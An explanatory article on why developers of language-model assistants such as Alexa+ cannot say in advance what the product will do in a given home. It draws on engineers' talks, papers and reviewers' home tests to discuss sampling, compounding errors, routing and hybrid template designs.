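# Why developers often cannot say in advance what a language-model product will do for a given user

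## What it means to ask whether a product can do something

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces new text one small piece at a time. Companies build language models into products such as chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example), coding assistants, and voice assistants like Alexa+, the version of Amazon's home assistant that the company began giving to early users in 2025. Developers test these products before releasing them, but they often can't reliably tell a customer whether a product will do a particular thing for her, so she has to find out by trying.

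Someone considering a new speaker for her kitchen may want to know whether it will start the coffee machine when she asks in her own words rather than with a set command. This involves three questions: whether the product can ever do this; whether it will do it in her kitchen, with her machine and her way of talking; and how often it will work if she asks every morning.

A question about whether a product can do something can have several correct answers. Suppose a manufacturer has filmed its smart speaker starting a coffee machine on request. One buyer asks hers to do the same, but it never works because the coffee machine is in her husband's account, which the speaker can't access. Her neighbour has the same speaker and coffee machine, with the accounts set up correctly, and gets coffee on nine mornings in ten. The answer is "yes" if we are asking whether the speaker can ever start a coffee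 machine, "no" if we are asking whether it will do so in the buyer's home, and "nine times in ten" if we are asking how often it works for her neighbour.

Answers about real coffee machines have varied in much the same way. In January 2026 Bosch announced that owners of one of its espresso machines could control every aspect of it by talking to Alexa+, according to Men's Gear's *Bosch Brings Alexa Plus To Its 800 Series Espresso Machines*. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, had already connected her own Bosch machine. At one point Alexa+ replied that it "can't actually make coffee", according to Futurism's *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*. In a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox as *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), Tuohy complains that the assistant fails to run her coffee routine reliably and gives a different excuse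 almost every time. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) describes the same fault after a year-long home test.

### What counts as "can"

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score, across a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can draw out of a model, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the model's probability of success on each task. Below a tiny threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a higher one, the model solves the task dependably rather than by a lucky guess. Whether a product that succeeds nine mornings in ten "can" do the task depends on where the higher threshold is set, which the definition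 doesn't specify.

A single success shows that a product can do a task, but a single failure shows very little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item because its output happened to go wrong that time, because the question was ambiguous, or because the software that reads the answer misread it. Even a long run of failures may mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, advises that when a leading model fails a test task on all of a hundred attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. So a developer who says "no, it can't" often has weaker evidence than one who says "yes, it can", though neither answer tells a buyer much about how the product will perform for her.

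### Assistants built from lists

Older voice assistants put their makers in a better position. Home Assistant, a free program for controlling a house, still ships one, named Assist. Volunteers write sentence templates for it, and Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* gives this example:

`(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`

The user may say "turn" or "switch", may include or omit "the", and must name a room. That makes four wordings per room, so in a house with ten rooms the template covers forty sentences, and a person could write them all down. When a sentence matches the template, the program extracts the room and carries out a fixed action.

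When no template fits, Assist replies that it could not understand. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* warns that a small change of wording can cause this. This can be irritating, but the user doesn't have to guess, because the templates are public and a test page shows whether a given sentence matches one. Error messages also reveal differences between households. Assist gives one message if no device in the house has the name the user said, and another if the user has not opened the device to voice control.

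The older Alexa had a looser design. An outside developer who wanted to add a "skill", an add-on for some purpose such as planning trips, had to list the actions it could perform, which Amazon calls intents. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* allows at most 250 intents per skill. For each intent, the developer wrote sample phrases, with slots for the parts that vary, such as a city or a date. Users did not have to match the phrases word for word. In Amazon's *Design the Sample Utterances and Intents for Your Skill*, a weather skill lists "what is the weather" and several similar phrases, and a user who asks "How is the weather today?" will "most likely" still reach the right intent.

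"Most likely" is a concession that nobody could list every phrase that would work, and that a request could trigger the wrong action. Jeffress (2018), in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, presented a catch-all for requests that fit nothing on the list, because Alexa might otherwise map them to some intent and give an unexpected response. But the list of actions was fixed, and the developer knew what was on it before the first customer spoke. A skill with three intents could only perform one of the three, possibly the wrong one, or fall back on the catch-all.

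Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech whom Pattison Tuohy interviewed, calls these older assistants "template matchers". Some people miss them. In *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, mobiFlip's reviewer wrote that he went back to the old Alexa after a week with the new one, and that he preferred an assistant that says plainly it doesn't know how to help to one that gets simple commands wrong.

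### How a language model produces a reply

Inside a language model there is no list of actions to consult. A reply comes about in four steps:

1. The product's software puts together one long text, the context. It contains the developer's instructions, whatever the software has on file about the user and her devices, the conversation so far, and the new request.
2. From this text the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A piece is a word or a part of a word.
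3. The software draws one piece at random, so that a piece with a probability of 60% comes up about six times in ten. This draw is called sampling.
4. The software adds the piece to the end of the text and returns to step 2. It stops when it draws a piece that stands for the end of the reply.

If the product is to act and not merely talk, some of the pieces spell out a tool call, a structured command that other software then runs. Small chances of error add up along the way. Suppose a command takes twenty pieces, and at each of them the model gives a probability of 99.5% to pieces that keep the command correct. The chance that the whole command comes out right is 0.995 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 90%. That is the neighbour's nine mornings in ten, from a model that is very nearly right at every step. (The figures are invented. In ordinary conversation an odd word often does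 no harm, whereas a wrong device name in a command usually does.)

The developer can remove the randomness, up to a point, by having the software take the most probable piece every time. The same context then yields the same reply, at least in principle. Riedl grants that one could "tamp it all down", which would make the assistant worse at conversation and bedtime stories. Even then, the developer would not have a list of what the product does, because nobody knows the reply to a given context until someone runs the model on it. Contexts also hardly ever repeat. The buyer says "get the coffee going" on Monday and "coffee, please" on Tuesday, and by Tuesday the conversation history has changed as well.

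In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early statement of the problem, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that whole areas of a model's competence may remain unknown until somebody supplies an input that calls on them, so developers release systems without knowing how they will respond to untested inputs. One of their examples is *AI Dungeon*, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 model for fantasy role-playing. The makers meant it to tell stories, but it retained most of GPT-3's abilities, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

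In the same paper, Ganguli and colleagues report that developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they make the model larger, yet particular skills may arrive with little warning. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Models have improved enormously since 2022 and three-digit sums are no longer a challenge, but average error is still easier to predict than particular skills.

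### The model and the product

So far the model has taken most of the blame. A buyer never meets a model on its own, though. She meets a product, and a good many other parts have to work before there is coffee:

- the microphone and the speech recognition, which turn a mumble across a noisy kitchen into text;
- the instructions that the developer has written for the model, which may change from one week to the next;
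- the memory of earlier conversations, and the record of which devices the household owns and what it calls them;
- the tools, including the connection that the manufacturer of the coffee machine has built;
- filters that block some requests or replies;
- the servers, the home network and the coffee machine, which may be out of water.

Some of these parts do not belong to the company that sells the speaker. Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* describes a toolkit that lets appliance makers connect their own features to Alexa+, so that a request about a muddy football shirt can select one of a washing machine's thirty cycles. If the manufacturer has connected the machine badly, even an excellent language model will not find the right cycle.

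The model may also vary within one product. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a system in which a household can assign a different language model to each speaker. By default, the system also combines the older template design with the newer one. Assist first tries to match each request to a template, and passes it to the language model only if nothing matches. A template handles "Turn on the kitchen light", while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" may go to the model. The developer can say in advance what the product will do with requests that match a template, but has to hedge about the rest.

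A test score for a model is therefore weak evidence about a product. Anthropic makes this point about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It says that anyone testing an agent is testing the model together with its harness, the software that supplies the context and runs the tool calls.

An intermittent failure may have a cause other than sampling. A reviewer at Android Authority, in *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable as it* (2026), found that "Set a calendar event for tomorrow noon" sometimes worked and sometimes created an event titled "tomorrow noon". She could not find out why, because the product keeps no log that users can read, and the article doesn't make clear whether Google's older assistant or its newer language model was answering.

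### Why nobody can test everything

Developers cannot test a product on everything that people might say to it. Even if users had a vocabulary of just 1,000 words and every request were exactly ten words long, there would be 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible strings. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 30,000 trillion years.

Most of these strings are gibberish, such as "lamp seven because the the", and do not need testing. Suppose that after any given beginning only 50 of the 1,000 words would make sense as the next one. That still leaves 50^10 requests, or roughly 10^17, which would take about 3,000 years to test at the same speed. This covers one household in only one state. Ten devices that can each be on or off give a home 1,024 states, which brings the total to about three million years. Each request would also need more than one attempt because of sampling. The estimate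 also leaves out the conversation history, which can run to thousands of words.

Developers can know what a product will do even when it has too many possible inputs to test, provided they know a rule that covers them all. Nobody has tried a pocket calculator on every pair of numbers, but people are right to trust it because its engineers know the rule by which it adds, and that rule covers the untested pairs. Similarly, people could say endlessly many things to Assist, but each one either fits a template or gets a refusal. A language model has no such rule that anyone can read off and check. If it handles "get the coffee going" correctly, it will probably handle "get some coffee going" too, but this is a guess based on how similar the requests are, and nobody can prove such a guess for requests that no one has tried.

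### Rates and single results

Developers can test a sample of requests. Suppose a company tries 1,000 coffee requests, chosen at random from those customers actually make, and 900 succeed. The success rate over all such requests is then very likely between 88% and 92%. If customers make a million of these requests a day, the company can expect around 100,000 failures a day and hire support staff accordingly. The estimate holds only as long as the sample resembles actual use, and detecting failures that occur once in many thousands of requests takes far larger samples.

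The buyer wants to know instead whether the product will work in her own home. Suppose every household gets coffee on nine mornings in ten. Or suppose nine households in ten get coffee every morning and the tenth never does. A company that tries one request in each of 1,000 homes will count about 900 successes either way, and cannot tell from the count which is the case. If the failures are spread evenly, the buyer learns almost nothing from one good morning, and her chance for tomorrow is still 90%. If they all fall on the same households, she can find out from one trial in her own kitchen whether the product will work there, which she could not learn from any amount of testing in other homes.

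Actual products presumably mix the two. Under the mobiFlip review, several readers replied that Alexa+ worked well in their homes, and one suspected this was because his set-up was fairly basic. He may be right, but a handful of comments is not a measurement, and satisfied and dissatisfied customers comment at different rates. A developer could check his guess by repeating the same requests many times in simple and complicated homes. If Alexa+ failed more often in complicated homes, the developer could give a buyer the failure rate for homes like hers, which would be more useful to her than the overall average. It would still be a rate, and it would not account for anything unusual about her own kitchen, such as a coffee machine in her husband's account.

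## How Alexa+ turns a spoken request into an action

Many steps have to work before a customer who asks for coffee gets it, and having the coffee machine in the wrong account disrupts only one of them. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer, helped build Alexa+ and described the whole sequence in 2025 at re:Invent, a conference run by Amazon's cloud-computing business. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of their talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Such transcripts contain mistakes (a camera points at a "football field" in Kazuya's first version and at a food bowl in the later one), but the two versions agree on how the system works.

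The bowl belongs to Daisy, Rupanagudi's golden retriever. Someone comes to feed her while the family is at work, and a camera made by Ring, an Amazon company, points at the bowl. Rupanagudi asked Alexa+ to let him know if Daisy hasn't been fed by noon. He says he now gets a notification on any day when nobody has come.

### From a sentence to a command

Speech recognition first turns the request into text, and every later step works from that text, including any mistakes in it. *From Demo to Production*, by the Amazon engineers Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026), describes how these mistakes affect video search on Alexa+. A request for *Life is Ruff* is transcribed as "Life is Rough", and if the microphone cuts out early, *Catch Me If You Can* becomes "Catch me if you". Losing the word "not" from Daisy's request would reverse its meaning.

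Next, the software collects what it has on file about the household. Tran said that it starts as soon as it detects the word "Alexa", before the customer has asked for anything. It looks up the customer's account and the device's time zone, which it needs to interpret "noon". For this request it also needs a list of the cameras in the house and the fact that Daisy is a golden retriever. A language model that lacks such facts may make them up. Tran gave the example of a home with 5 speakers where the model behaves as if there were 67 and sends the music to one that doesn't exist.

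The model then has to choose an "expert", Amazon's name for a piece of software that does one kind of job. There are experts for notifications, reminders and calendars, and all three seem plausible for the request about Daisy. Tran thought this was probably the hardest and most important step, because later steps can hardly make up for a wrong choice. For example, a calendar entry reading "feed Daisy" at noon would not help Rupanagudi if nothing checked the camera.

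Each expert has an API, a set of named commands that other software can send it. The model has to choose a command, such as the one that creates a reminder, and then fill in its blanks, called parameters. Tran listed the time, the condition, how often to check, whom to notify and what the message should say. Rupanagudi's sentence included some of these, but the model has to infer the others. He didn't say whether he wanted the check at weekends, or whether a 6 a.m. breakfast counts as feeding her "by noon".

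Filling in the details of a command is harder for a language model than it was for the assistants it replaced. In the Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted, Riedl explains that the older systems looked for a keyword and then expected one to three more words, such as a radio station after "play radio". The newer ones have to write the entire command in the exact form the receiving software accepts, which gives them another chance to make a mistake.

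Finally, the system has to carry out the command. It must acknowledge the request within a couple of seconds and then, every day while the request stands, recognise from the camera whether a cream-coloured dog has eaten. If all goes well, Rupanagudi hears nothing, but he would also hear nothing if the system had set up the request wrongly. He could only tell the difference by leaving the bowl empty until noon one day and seeing whether his phone buzzes.

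### Five steps at 98 percent

Tran warned that in a system with this many steps "the errors compound". He gave no figures, so suppose that each of the five steps before execution (speech, household facts, expert, command and parameters) comes out right 98% of the time. The chance that all five do is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the assistant handles about 77% of requests correctly and gets nearly one in four wrong. This estimate doesn't include errors in interpreting camera images.

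Multiplying in this way assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, which is often false. If the speaker stands next to a noisy extractor fan, speech recognition garbles the sentence, and the model then picks the wrong expert and the wrong parameters too. When several failures occur in the same request, fewer are spread across other requests, so more requests succeed than multiplying predicts.

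If a request takes five steps and each step fails 2% of the time, the overall success rate depends on how often the failures fall on the same requests. If they never do, 10% of requests fail, and if they always do, only 2% fail. The true success rate is therefore between 90% and 98%. When each step succeeds 95% of the time, the range is 75% to 95%. Failures do compound across steps, but multiplying the success rates, which assumes that failures are independent, gives a result near the bottom of each range.

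The developer can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on requests for which all the earlier steps succeeded. The product of the five rates is then the exact overall success rate, whatever causes the failures. It is simpler to run whole requests from start to finish and count how many work. Either way, the result is an average, and it won't match the experience of the household with the extractor fan.

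The calculation also assumes that any wrong step makes the whole request fail, which is sometimes too strict. For example, the reminder expert and the notification expert might both have been able to look after Daisy. An assistant can also ask a question when it is unsure.

Amazon's engineers reduced the number of steps by merging groups of small commands into larger ones, so the software ran the model fewer times per request. Tran presented this as their most effective change for speed. It should also improve accuracy. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, three steps all succeed about 94% of the time, compared with about 90% for five. However, a larger command has more blanks to fill in, so it may fail more often than a small one.

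### Fixing the lights and breaking the music

The other remedy is to make each step more accurate, but the engineers found that they could not predict what a change would do. According to Kazuya's transcript, they began by adding examples to the context, each pairing a sentence a customer might say with the correct command. This helped, so they added another example whenever they ran into a bug, but after a while accuracy went down.

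Tran offered several explanations for the decline. The context had become overloaded, and a model given too much text may overlook the part that matters. The examples tied the model's behaviour too closely to particular cases. Some examples also contradicted each other, because some bugs needed opposite fixes. These explanations are plausible, but he gave them afterwards, and nobody on the team seems to have predicted the decline. The team eventually removed many of the examples.

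Tran said that adding correct but redundant instructions, such as a line telling the model to use the "create reminder" command to create reminders, lowered accuracy. Redesigning the commands so that their purpose was obvious without explanation worked better.

To act on "turn on the lights", a model needs information about which lamps the household has, so the engineers added a list to its context. With the list there, the model did worse on requests to play music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because solving one problem kept producing another elsewhere.

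A program built from templates is much less prone to this. Adding a sentence about lamps to Assist doesn't change the sentences about music, and if two templates overlap, a developer can find the overlap by reading them. A language model works from the whole context, so the list of lamps is part of the calculation even when the customer hasn't mentioned lamps.

The natural solution is to supply the list only when the request is about lighting, but this requires another part of the product to decide what the request is about before the model sees it, and that part can be wrong too. Tran described choosing what to include as a process of trial and error.

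The engineers noticed that models give somewhat more weight to instructions near the end of the context, so moving a paragraph can also change what the product does, even if every word stays the same. The order also affects speed. Most of the context is identical from one request to the next, and the software can save time by storing the results of processing it. It can reuse those results only up to the first change in the text, so the engineers had to put stable material first and changeable material last. The fastest position for an instruction may therefore not be the one that gives the most accurate results.

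Tran didn't give the size of any of these effects. Support for lamps may have lowered the success rate of music requests by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points, and a customer would notice only the larger drop. But even small effects make it hard to say what the product can do. Suppose Amazon has tested 10,000 music requests, and an engineer then rewrites the instructions for lighting. The music results came from the old version, so to know whether they still hold, the company has to run the music tests again, along with those for timers, shopping lists and dogs.

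### Speed and personality

Once the assistant was accurate enough, it was too slow. People will wait a few seconds while a chatbot writes a reply, but they expect a light to turn on almost immediately when they ask. Tran explained that models process incoming text much faster than they produce new text. With the models his team used, a piece of output took at least a hundred times as long as a piece of input.

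This made chain of thought, in which developers get a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, too slow for the finished product. The reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer, which in some cases makes the answer more likely to be right. It also helps engineers find out where a request went wrong. But the customer has to wait while the model writes all of it. If a command takes 20 pieces and the reasoning before it takes 100, she waits about six times as long for her lamp. Amazon's engineers therefore used written reasoning during development and switched it off in the product.

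The team gave up some accuracy for speed, so a test with the reasoning switched on is a test of a slightly different product from the one customers use at home. Models have become much faster and better since the team made these decisions, and Tran said that techniques his colleagues had to invent were standard by the time of the talk. The compromise may have changed since then, but any extra computing that improves an answer still takes time.

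To shorten the wait, the software also sends the request to a small, fast model and a larger, slower one at the same time, and starts acting on the small model's answer. If the large model's answer matches, the customer has saved time. If it differs, the software discards the first answer and starts again. This is safe only for actions that have no lasting effect or that the software can undo. For example, looking up a list of cameras twice does no harm, but playing music by mistake in a child's bedroom could wake the child.

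The push for accuracy and speed also made the assistant "more and more robotic", so the engineers deliberately put some of the variation back. A customer who says "turn on the lights" wants the same result every time, but one who says "I'm bored" presumably wants different suggestions. Tran's examples of good replies included offering music, returning to an earlier chat about holidays, and telling a bad joke.

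In its account of the 2025 launch, Amazon acknowledged that such variation may be acceptable in a chat but isn't when the model controls devices in someone's home. A developer can partly limit variation to conversation, for instance by switching off sampling when the model is writing a command. But the product must first determine whether the user is asking for an action. "It's dark in here" may be a request for light or a remark about the weather. Riedl says that nobody has really worked out how to train a language model to recognise when it should be exact and when it should be free.

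Customers now influence the mixture too. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, says they can choose among personality styles, from brief to sassy. A style presumably works by adding instructions to the model's context, so two customers who chose different styles would give the model different texts even if they said the same words.

### More than seventy models

The description so far has referred to "the model" for simplicity, but Alexa+ uses more than one. In Automated's June 2026 interview, *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era*, Rausch says that Alexa+ draws on more than 70 models, which Amazon trains and adjusts for different tasks. Amazon's own models handle most of the traffic, and other companies supply some of the rest. Customers don't choose among them and, in his view, don't care which one they get.

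Using many models can make a product more predictable, because a model that does one narrow job may do it very consistently. Mehta and colleagues measured this for the part of video search that labels the words in a request, such as labelling "Marvel" as a franchise. They repeated and reworded requests and counted how often the label stayed the same. A small model trained for the job kept the same label 99.5% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a much larger general model, which sometimes labelled "Marvel" as a film title. The small model's labels were also about 20% more accurate, which matters because a model can be consistently wrong. These are Amazon's figures for its own system, and they cover only one step of one service.

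Choosing which model handles each request is called routing, and it adds another step that can fail. The video search system routes each request by a quick estimate of its difficulty. Mehta and colleagues give the example of "New Dean Potter documentary", which looks like a simple search for a person, a genre and a date. But Dean Potter is the subject of the film, not a cast member, and the catalogue has no field for subjects. The estimate is therefore too low, and the system detects the error only when the search comes back.

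Routing can also add randomness. *LLMRouter* (2026) includes a prompt that tells one language model to split a question into parts, read descriptions of several other models, and name the best one for each part. If the software samples the router's reply, the same question may go to different models at different times. Tran said only that Amazon uses a combination of techniques. Even a router with no randomness can send two nearly identical sentences to different models. A customer who finds that "get the coffee going" works can't be sure that "get some coffee going" will reach the same model.

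Amazon can also replace the models while the product is running. Rausch said of choosing a model, "if there's a better tool tomorrow, we'll choose the better tool tomorrow." If the company replaced each of its 70 models once a year, on different dates, some part of the assistant would change about every five days. Most customers would never notice most of these changes, which would presumably be improvements on average. But the results of a trial in the customer's own kitchen, otherwise the best evidence she can get, go out of date sooner than she may think.

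Developers can limit the damage from bad routing. In the video system, a second, more forgiving search always runs alongside the fast one, so its results are ready if the fast search finds nothing convincing. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to score the quality of the top five results on a scale where 1 is perfect, having checked its judgement against three human experts on 281 requests. With the second search, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for titles that speech recognition had distorted, and from 0.58 to 0.65 for titles that the customer had misremembered. The score for simple requests stayed at 0.83. The gains are large, but a customer who asks for a programme by name probably expects better than 0.71.

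### Taking the model out of simple commands

If the language model makes a product unpredictable, a developer can stop using it where it isn't needed. Tran gave the example of "Alexa, stop", which he said a language model could handle but would be overkill. It isn't clear what Alexa+ uses to handle it, because elsewhere in the talk he uses the same phrase to illustrate how Amazon saves time on repeated runs of a language model.

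Home Assistant's design, in which Assist tries its templates before any language model, is easier to inspect. In Home Assistant's example of the two working together, a user says "Add milk to my shopping list", which fits a template, and a fixed rule adds the milk. She then says "Add rice". This doesn't mention a list, so it goes to the language model, which also receives her recent commands and can infer where the rice belongs. If speech recognition got the words right and the software is working, the milk is certain to end up on the list and the rice very probably will too.

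For requests that fit a rule, this removes most of the compounding of errors. Of the five steps in the earlier calculation, only speech recognition remains probabilistic, while the others become entries in a table that someone wrote and can check. If each probabilistic step succeeds 98% of the time, the overall success rate rises from about 90% to 98%. The developer's list of working sentences also stays valid when a colleague rewrites the model's instructions or replaces the model. According to Home Assistant, simple commands run faster this way too.

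Rules make exact wording matter again, which Amazon wanted to avoid. Rupanagudi called the old style of talking to the assistant "Alexa speak". Rules can also match requests they weren't meant for. Suppose a rule silences the speaker whenever a request begins with "stop". If a customer says "stop checking on Daisy at weekends", the speaker goes silent but the weekend notifications continue. The developer can restrict the rule to the single word "stop", but then "stop it, please" goes to the model.

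Nobody would have written a rule for the request about Daisy. It would have had to combine a pet, a camera, a deadline and a notification, and another customer would have needed a different rule, such as one to check whether her son had practised the piano. According to Riedl, the companies want assistants that can chain services together like this on the spot, which the older technology could not do. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom the Verge article also quotes, thinks the new technology will never match the old technology's accuracy at the old tasks. For him the question is whether the wider range is worth the loss of accuracy. A hybrid design lets a developer avoid making that choice for the whole product at once, but the developer still has to make it for every kind of request.

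Google has tried splitting the work between two language models. According to Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over*, the company's new home assistant uses a pared-down model for lights, timers and music, and switches to a more talkative one when the user says "let's chat". Anish Kattukaran, who is in charge of Google's home products, told Gizmodo that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". A fixed rule can guarantee that, but a restricted model can't. Still, because the user chooses the mode, the product doesn't have to infer whether she wants to give a command or have a conversation. The arrangement may not last, since Kattukaran eventually wants the more powerful system to run everything, according to the Verge article.

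Users of a hybrid assistant may also find it harder to learn what it can do. Home Assistant publishes its templates, but most products don't show which sentences follow a rule and which go to a model, so the same assistant seems dependable on some days and erratic on others. The older Alexa at least told users when they had reached its limits. Rausch says an early principle of Alexa+ was "no dead ends", meaning that if the assistant can't do something yet, it should be able to talk about it and help the customer find another way. That is more helpful than a refusal, as long as the explanation is correct.

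Fixed rules can also limit a model instead of replacing it. In Amazon's video search, the language model may only rank titles that the software has already retrieved from the catalogue, so it can't recommend a film that doesn't exist. Parental controls remove unsuitable titles before the ranking begins, and nothing the model produces can bring them back. The developer still can't say which film a family will get, but can say that it won't be one of the removed titles. Even this depends partly on how the software interprets what the user says. Many families never switch to a child's profile, so the software must recognise from a request for something "to watch with my 12-year-old" that it should apply the filter on an adult's account.

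How much the rules can handle also depends on what people ask for, and as the model gets better at handling requests that nobody wrote a rule for, people make more of them. Mehta and colleagues report that complex requests, such as "movies for date-night?", made up under 1% of searches on Amazon's Fire TV two years earlier and now make up nearly 6%. They attribute the rise to Alexa+ getting better at conversation.

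## What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home did in people's homes

Reviewers who use Alexa+ at home can see whether the light came on, which is what a buyer cares about, but not which expert or command the software chose. Several have now lived with the assistant for weeks or months, and most describe what happened without counting how often it worked. David Pogue, who has reviewed technology for decades, did count. Writing as pogueman in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, he says he gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, apparently in the summer of 2026, and that it got about half right.

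### A count of 135 tasks

Pogue used an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, that Amazon had lent him. He connected his own thermostats, doorbell cameras, speakers and accounts, and filmed the session. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's page of "50+ things to try".

Calendar commands worked flawlessly. He could order an Uber by voice, and Alexa+ found him a suitable train to New York. It handled music badly, though the old Alexa had done this well. When he requested Dave Brubeck's "Take Five", he got Wes Montgomery, then Gerry Mulligan, then silence. Alexa+ could read the temperature from his thermostats but not change it, and the app listed his Sonos speaker as a light.

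Pogue spent hours finding the single cause of the music problem. The software had recorded his Spotify account as free, and free accounts can't request particular songs. The songs played after he removed the account and added it again. One wrong entry can therefore cause many failures. If 20 of the 135 tasks had failed for this reason (Pogue doesn't say how many did), correcting the entry would have raised his score from about 50% to about 65%.

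Pogue's tasks came from Amazon's page, which advertises the newest and most ambitious features, so they weren't a random sample of what people ask for. The usual margin of error therefore doesn't show how often Alexa+ would succeed in ordinary use, though for a random sample of 135 tasks with half correct it would give a range of 42% to 58%. One advertised feature, producing a podcast on request, failed on all four of his attempts. A customer who mostly sets timers would presumably see fewer failures. The tasks are a fairer test of whether Alexa+ does what Amazon advertises, and it did poorly on that test. One of the suggestions involved texting a friend, and Alexa+ couldn't yet send texts.

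Amazon told Pogue that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having" and that it had begun to fix several of the bugs. This may well be true. Its engineers had read through his history of requests, with his permission, and Amazon could presumably calculate a failure rate across many homes, but its statement to him didn't include one. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) says that customers engage with Alexa two to three times more than before, but this measures use, not success. When Pogue ordered Thai food, he had to answer "Grubhub" four times before Alexa+ settled on that delivery service, which would add more to a count of interactions than getting it right the first time.

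### One coffee machine over a year

Tuohy's coffee machine tells us less about Alexa+ in general, but more about how a single request fails, because she kept trying it. She got early access in July 2025. As Tuohy reports in *24 hours with Alexa Plus*, she already had a routine, a stored series of actions, that switched on her Bosch machine and started a coffee when she asked Alexa to make one. Her first attempts with the new assistant went like this:

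1. She asked for a coffee in her usual words. Alexa+ apologised and said that it couldn't actually make coffee.
2. She asked it to run her "make me a coffee" routine. It asked which of her two coffee routines she meant, and then ran the one she chose.
3. For her second cup she left the routine out and told Alexa+ to ask the machine for a "coffee grande". This worked.
4. The next morning she asked for the routine again. Alexa+ replied, "I can't run Routines on demand."

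The first two attempts point to a fault in how Alexa+ turned Tuohy's words into a command. It mentioned coffee when it refused, so speech recognition had caught the important word. The machine, the network and Bosch's connection were evidently working, since the routine ran once she reworded the request. According to Tuohy, Alexa+ thought she was asking the assistant itself for coffee, when she wanted it to run something in her house. The old Alexa didn't have to make this distinction, because her phrase simply triggered the routine.

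The fourth attempt is harder to explain, because asking for the routine had worked a day earlier. The cause could be sampling, slightly different wording, or a change Amazon made overnight. Tuohy had no way to find out. She mentions Reddit threads suggesting that some older skills were not working properly with the new assistant.

The problems continued after early access. In the December 2025 article that Digitpatrox reposted, Tuohy was still getting changing excuses from Alexa+. Bosch announced its dedicated connection the following month, but the year-long test that VirasoroVirtual summarised found that Alexa+ still couldn't make coffee reliably, even with a Bosch machine integrated for that purpose. The summary doesn't name the woman who ran the test, but her coffee machine and dates match Tuohy's, so this may be the same kitchen a year later rather than a second case.

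### A fan for fifteen minutes

The old Alexa also used to respond correctly when Tuohy said, "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes". By autumn 2025, Tuohy writes in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough*, Alexa+ sometimes told her that it had to create a routine, and then didn't run the routine. At other times it said "Sure", started the fan and never turned it off. She tried a dozen times without getting a consistent response.

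The request contains two actions. Starting the fan takes one command, which the software can send immediately. Stopping it in fifteen minutes requires some part of the product to store an instruction and act on it later. The fan started and kept running, so the first command had arrived and the second had either got lost or never existed. Tuohy suspected that the model had mistranslated her request or that the API had a gap. She could have separated the two actions by turning the fan on and then asking Alexa+ to turn it off in fifteen minutes. If the second request failed on its own, rewording the original sentence would probably not help.

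Someone testing the fan could easily record a failure as a success if they hear "Sure", hear the fan start and leave the room, because the failure only shows up 15 minutes later.

In another house, Alexa+ handled a request that sounds harder. When Dan Wroclawski remarked that it was "really damp in the bathroom", Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan, according to Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). A template for switching on fans would have missed his remark because it doesn't mention a fan. But the request took only one command, and Alexa+ didn't have to remember anything. The earlier request, which Alexa+ failed to carry out, was easier to understand but required a slightly more complicated action.

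### What worked

Wroclawski had been moving his smart home away from Alexa for about two years when he got the new version in October 2025. After his family had used it for a few months, he put the move on hold. He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name. He asked for his backyard lights to come on if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ built a routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The old Alexa had regularly had trouble with his five-year-old son's pauses and repeated words, but the new one understood him almost every time.

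A reviewer for Tom's Guide also found after three months that Alexa+ understood her four-year-old, who has a speech delay. In India, Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* describes an assistant that follows a mixture of Hindi and English and generally understands both the reviewer's nine-year-old son and his 70-year-old mother. A system that depends on exact phrases serves such users badly, so the new version may be more predictable for them than the old one.

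Alexa+ also accepts several commands at once. In the article about her fan, Tuohy says she can ask it to dim the lights, adjust the thermostat, lock the front door, turn off the lights upstairs and remind her about the rubbish, "and it all happens". With the old Alexa, she would have given five separate commands.

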